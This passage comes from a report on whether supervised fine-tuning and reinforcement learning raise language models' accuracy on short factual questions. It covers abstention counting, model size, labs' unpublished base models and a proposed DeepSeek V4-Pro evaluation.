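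| Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | already tuned | PopQA | not counted | RL up 10 points, SFT up 1 |

None of the studies in the table that found higher accuracy on short questions both let the model decline to answer and counted how often it did. SFT added only about 1 to 5 points on average when the starting model already answered in roughly the right form. The large gains came in studies that gave the base model no worked examples or used RL on an already tuned model.

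### Larger models and unpublished data

Apart from two Google models, the training experiments used open models of at most 72 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 15 billion. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion of them for each token. In FLAN and *R-Tuning*, only the larger models gained much. Larger models' wrong answers are also more often close to the right one, so tuning might bring out more knowledge in a leading model than it did in Qwen or Llama. It might equally bring out less, because a leading model already recalls most of what it stores.

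Outsiders can't check whether the gains hold for the leading American laboratories' best models, because the laboratories don't publish the base versions or the data they use to tune them. Even some simple tests require more than access to the tuned model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* measures how well a model predicts new text, but it compares only DeepSeek's own base models because other companies' interfaces don't allow the test.

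A laboratory could supply much of the missing evidence without releasing any weights. DeepSeek has already published half of what is needed for V4-Pro. DeepSeek would have to give the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the final model the same 25 worked examples, turn reasoning off, grade all three by the same rules, and report right, wrong and declined answers separately.
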